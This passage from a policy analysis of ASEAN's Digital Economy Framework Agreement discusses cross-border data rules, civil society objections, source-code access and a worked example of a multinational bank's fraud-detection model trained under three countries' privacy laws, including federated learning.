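Outside DEFA, ASEAN has also worked on data transfers. Its digital ministers endorsed a framework on cross-border cloud computing at their meeting in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. Malaysia proposed the project, and the Asian Business Law Institute wrote the framework, which covers data flows between countries and the protection of data after it leaves a country. The Malaysian agency in charge describes it as a set of common principles in a statement reported by TechNode Global.

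The framework's most concrete idea is the trusted data corridor, an arrangement that two ASEAN states set up by agreement. An annex suggests what the agreement should contain. An addendum applies the framework to finance and health, including data localisation and public authorities' access to data in those sectors.

A corridor might solve the bank problem better than a general treaty rule. Two governments could agree that banks from one may store records in the other, provided that the home supervisors can always access those records. The drawback is that eleven members form 55 pairs, so covering the region could take up to 55 agreements, and a company working across it could again face different conditions for each pair of countries.

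### Objections from unions and civil society

The most persistent complaint about DEFA is secrecy. On 23 October 2025, the day before ministers announced that the talks were substantially concluded, digital rights groups, labour organisations and consumer advocates delivered a joint letter asking for more openness, according to the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* (2025). In ITUC-Asia Pacific's *No to Secret Digital Trade Deals* (2026), Asia-Pacific trade unions objected that the talks were going ahead without meaningful union participation.

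The requests continued after the talks ended. Liang (2026), in *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact*, reports a September call for ASEAN to release the text. The Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page lists a story from the day after the signing in which labour groups again criticised the lack of transparency.

Governments have a fair reason to keep trade talks closed, since negotiators make fewer concessions when every draft is public, but that reason no longer applies once ministers have signed. Companies also need the text to prepare for May 2027.

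The groups' other worry is DEFA's contents. In their statement, which the Consumers' Association of Penang also published, they fear that DEFA could put unrestricted data flows ahead of people's rights over their personal information, strengthen technology monopolies and leave governments less room to regulate.

Gan's promise of safeguards for privacy and national security is a partial answer, and a ban limited to "unnecessary" localisation would leave governments considerable room. But this conflicts with ERIA's advice. The CPTPP wording that ERIA prefers would make it easier to challenge not only protectionist storage rules but also those that governments adopt in good faith to protect privacy.

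Supporters also point to economic gains. CSIS, an Indonesian think tank, argues that differences between national rules are a barrier for small firms. If so, common rules could help small firms as well as the large technology companies that the critics have in mind.

The headline forecast is less convincing. Ranosa-Joshi reports that policymakers hope DEFA will help lift the region's digital economy to as much as 2 trillion US dollars by 2030, about twice what current trends would produce. That figure comes from a 2023 study for ASEAN by the Boston Consulting Group. A newer report by Google, Temasek and Bain, which Cepeda cites, projects 368 billion dollars for 2026 and more than 1 trillion only by 2035. The two studies may define the digital economy differently, but on the newer figures it would have to grow more than fivefold between 2026 and 2030 to reach 2 trillion.

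## What the data rules mean for AI systems

ERIA's main papers on data flows barely discuss AI. Oikawa's 2024 brief mentions AI only as an area of synergy with DFFT. The survey by Watanabe and colleagues lists a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions among several rights people may have over their data. ERIA's researchers dealt with AI more directly in short briefs during 2025.

In *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, Prilliadi (2025) argues that inconsistent policies and fragmented datasets hold back AI in the region. Applications may also fail local users if the data behind them does not reflect ASEAN's languages and cultures. Prilliadi recommends flexible AI provisions in DEFA, sandboxes where small firms can try out AI, and policies that promote more diverse datasets.

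The brief offers little evidence that national AI policy brings economic benefits. Prilliadi compares countries' scores for AI governance with the share of GDP that AI might add by 2030, and finds that countries with AI strategies do better on both. But the GDP projections date from 2020, before generative AI became widespread, and richer countries may find it easier to write strategies and to use AI.

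Open government data is data that public bodies publish for anyone to reuse, such as rainfall records or company registers. In *Strengthening Open Government Data for Digital Cooperation in ASEAN* (August 2025), Prilliadi and Mahusin found that the region has no common standard for this data and proposed that DEFA provide one. A common standard would help AI developers because much of the data is not personal, so the rules on sending personal data abroad do not apply to it. At a ministerial meeting in Kuala Lumpur the same month, Aladdin Rillo, ERIA's managing director for policy, called for closer cooperation on AI standards and cross-border data governance (ERIA, 2025).

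### A fraud model trained on records from three countries

Suppose a banking group with subsidiaries in Singapore, the Philippines and Viet Nam wants an AI model that detects fraudulent payments. Training software runs the model on past payments that staff have labelled legitimate or fraudulent, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores match the labels.

The group has good reason to combine its records, because a scam that moves money through accounts in three countries may look harmless in each country's data. Rafitrandi and Setiawan (2026), in *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question*, cite more than 2,400 cross-border online fraud cases in Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2023. Malaysia recorded 47,854 online fraud cases in 2025, with losses of about 700 million US dollars.

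ERIA describes many of the laws that would apply to this model, but how they apply to it is mostly inference:

| Step | What ERIA covers | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing old records | Legal bases in each country | Whether they cover training |
| Pooling records and training abroad | Transfer rules | How they apply to training data |
| Sending live queries abroad | Transfer rules | Whether each query is a transfer |
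| Erasing a customer's data | Rights of deletion | What must happen to the trained model |
| Contesting a decision | Right concerning automated decisions | What counts as a human review |

The group first needs a legal basis for reusing the records, because customers supplied their details to make payments, not to train a model. In Singapore and the Philippines, it could rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. A legal basis is harder to establish in Viet Nam. A contract for a bank account probably covers checks on the customer's own payments, but it less clearly covers using those payment records to build a model for everyone else. Unless another exception applies, the group would need consent, and fraudsters, whose records it most wants to study, may refuse.

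The group then pools the records in Singapore. The Philippine subsidiary can sign a contract that guarantees comparable protection. The Vietnamese subsidiary has to file an impact assessment and keep its user data in Vietnam as well. It also needs a ministry's approval if the records count as "core" data. Replacing names with codes may not avoid these duties, because payment details can still identify a customer.

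If the group rents computers in a fourth country for training, the records cross another border and the contracts must bind the cloud company too. Once training ends, the group can copy the model anywhere if the weights do not count as personal data, because the transfer rules for personal data would no longer apply. Whether weights can count as personal data is unsettled, because some models memorise parts of their training data.

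Using the model can create new transfers. When a customer in Hanoi makes a payment, the bank might send her location, the amount and the recipient to a server in Singapore, which returns a fraud score. Her data has left Viet Nam even if the server deletes it immediately. Viet Nam does not require the impact assessment for transfers made for a payment, and the bank could argue that a fraud check is part of the payment. It could hardly argue the same about keeping her data to retrain the model. The bank could avoid these transfers by running a copy of the model in Viet Nam.

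Suppose she later closes her account and asks the bank to delete her data. Rules against money laundering usually require banks to keep payment records for several years, so the bank may refuse at first. After it deletes the records, their influence on the model's weights remains. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without her records, which is expensive if requests arrive every week.

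The bank could reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the training data into, say, twenty parts, training a small model on each and combining their scores. It would then retrain only the small model that used her records. But each small model learns from fewer examples of fraud, so accuracy may fall. The privacy laws in ERIA's survey give people rights over data, but it is uncertain whether regulators would extend a right of deletion to a model's weights.

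The right to contest a decision matters because even an accurate model will block many honest customers. Suppose the group handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A model that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand will block about 1,000 honest payments a day. About eleven in twelve blocked payments would be honest.

Where the law gives customers a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, the bank has to involve a person. But an employee in Manila who sees only a score of 0.93 from Singapore has nothing to review. The Philippine subsidiary would need a contract that requires the model's operator to explain each score, and its staff would need the authority to overrule the scores.

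### Training the model without moving the records

Federated learning trains a shared model while each participant keeps its own data. A coordinator sends the same starting model to the three banks. Each bank trains it on local records and returns only the changed weights, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to banks with more records, and sends out the new model for another round.

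Suppose the banks hold 5 million, 3 million and 2 million records, and local training moves one weight from 1.00 to 1.20, 1.10 and 0.90 respectively. The coordinator sets the shared weight to 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 1.11. It repeats this for every weight in the model, often over hundreds of rounds.

The payment records never leave their countries, and each bank can run the finished model in its own country. This removes the most obvious transfers, but each bank still needs a legal basis for the training. Deletion requests and disputed decisions are as difficult to handle as before.

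The updates can also leak information. If a bank calculates an update from a single payment, someone who sees the update can sometimes reconstruct the payment. Larger batches make this harder, but an attacker may still be able to work out from the updates or the finished model whether a particular customer's records were in the training data.

Two defences are common. Encryption can hide the individual updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, although with three banks, two could work together and subtract their own updates from the sum to find the third's. The banks can also limit how much any one record affects an update and add random noise. Because noise tends to hide rare patterns first, it can make fraud, which is rare, harder to detect.

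Federated learning would therefore suit the joint sandboxes that Oikawa proposed. Regulators from the three countries could try to reconstruct payments from the updates, then agree on how much noise is enough. They would also have to decide whether an update is personal data. If Viet Nam's regulator decided that updates were personal data and Singapore's did not, the Vietnamese bank might still need an impact assessment for them.

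### Larger datasets or more bargaining power

Freer data flows could give the region's developers larger and more representative datasets. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *The missing link in Asean's AI economy* that the region needs trusted cross-border data flows to succeed in AI. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* describes data rules as a bottleneck for AI in Brunei, Indonesia and Viet Nam. It also warns that a lack of data regulation may restrict data reuse in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

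More data does not automatically make a dataset representative. If nine-tenths of the fraud model's records came from Singapore, the model might flag ordinary Vietnamese payments as suspicious. Prilliadi gives two examples of how to build diverse datasets, Singapore's National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme and Thailand's ThaiLLM. Both are national programmes, which suggests that countries can make some progress without pooling data across borders.

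Freer flows might also benefit some countries much more than others. According to the OECD, Singapore received US$12.7 billion in venture capital for AI from 2015 to 2024, or 80% of the ASEAN total. The United States received US$594 billion. Data from poorer ASEAN members would probably go to developers in places that already have the money and skills to use it.

Supporters of localisation see it as leverage. If a foreign AI company can use Vietnamese bank records only inside Viet Nam, it has to build there or find a local partner, and the government can ask for jobs, investment or inspections in return. The OECD finds that Viet Nam's AI law, adopted in late 2025, stresses national sovereignty and data autonomy more than the EU law that inspired it. In *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), a page written before the agreement was signed, the digital rights group EngageMedia warns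 that free-flow rules could stop regulators from auditing algorithms and obtaining company data held abroad.

This leverage depends on the size of the market. A company may accept costly conditions to reach Indonesia's customers but withhold its service from a small country that imposes them. Local storage also does not guarantee local control. Between 2021 and 2025, Malaysia approved data centre investments worth about 35.6 billion US dollars from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google, according to Rafitrandi and Setiawan. Malaysian inspectors can reach the records in those data centres, but foreign companies run the machines.

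Localisation can help a supervisor get records quickly, but it is a poor way to get an explanation of a model, because a company can keep the customer data in Hanoi and its engineers and documents elsewhere. A law requiring companies to explain and test their models would address that problem directly. Localisation can also make it easier for a government to take the data.

### Source code and regulators' access

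Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write for a computer. Many trade agreements forbid governments from demanding it as a condition for selling software in their countries, because companies may fear that officials will pass their code to local rivals. But such a ban could hinder a regulator trying to find out why a fraud model keeps blocking a certain group of customers.

Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025), in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, want the treaty to include the ban but let regulators and courts examine code. They distinguish access from disclosure, because an inspector can read code on a secure computer without publishing it or taking ownership of it.

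Existing agreements differ in how much government access to source code they protect. The CPTPP lets governments require changes to code so that it complies with the law, but does not explicitly guarantee that they can see the code. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea allow access for investigations, enforcement and court cases. Its agreement with the EU also allows checks before a product goes on sale, which would suit high-risk systems such as medical software.

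The bans generally cover mass-market software. They would probably cover a fraud-detection product that a vendor sells to hundreds of banks, but might not cover a model that the banking group built for itself. Some national laws also give investigators access. In Malaysia, for example, investigators with a magistrate's warrant can compel access to encrypted data, including source code where necessary.

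Code may be the less informative part of an AI system. The program that trains a fraud model can be short and ordinary, while the model's behaviour depends mostly on its data and weights. Weights do not fit Mahusin and Prilliadi's definition of source code as human-readable instructions, so a ban on demanding source code might still let regulators ask for weights. But the UK and South Korean agreements also protect algorithms "expressed in that source code", and companies could argue for a broad reading that includes weights. Regulators can learn a good deal about a fraud model without its code or weights by sending it thousands of test payments and comparing the scores.

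Mahusin and Prilliadi published this advice in December 2025, but negotiators had largely finished DEFA's AI provisions by that October, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) had placed AI under cooperation on "emerging topics", to help regulators keep up with new technology. Before the text was final, JETRO described the provisions on AI and source code as cooperation and the sharing of good practice, without binding obligations.

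If the signed text matches that description, DEFA neither prevents a regulator from demanding code nor helps it obtain code from a company abroad. The Consumers' Association of Penang and other civil society groups feared that the treaty would limit governments' power to audit algorithms in finance, energy and transport. Their concern still applies to the CPTPP, which already binds Singapore and Viet Nam but not the Philippines.

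### Safety after a lawful transfer

Data-transfer rules govern what data goes into a model and where the model runs, but not whether it behaves safely. Even if the banking group met every requirement for consents, contracts and assessments, its model could still freeze the accounts of migrant workers whose payments home resemble a scam, or miss a new kind of fraud. No transfer rule requires the group to test for either failure before launch.

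Data transfer rules might cover the questions that users in Jakarta send abroad to a chatbot trained outside Indonesia on public text, but they would not stop the chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice.

Southeast Asian governments deal with such risks mainly through other instruments, many of them voluntary. ASEAN issued a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and later expanded it to cover generative AI. The OECD describes the guide as a framework that each country can adapt. Singapore also relies on voluntary guidelines, and its AI Safety Institute works on technical testing. Viet Nam's AI law is binding and classifies systems by risk.
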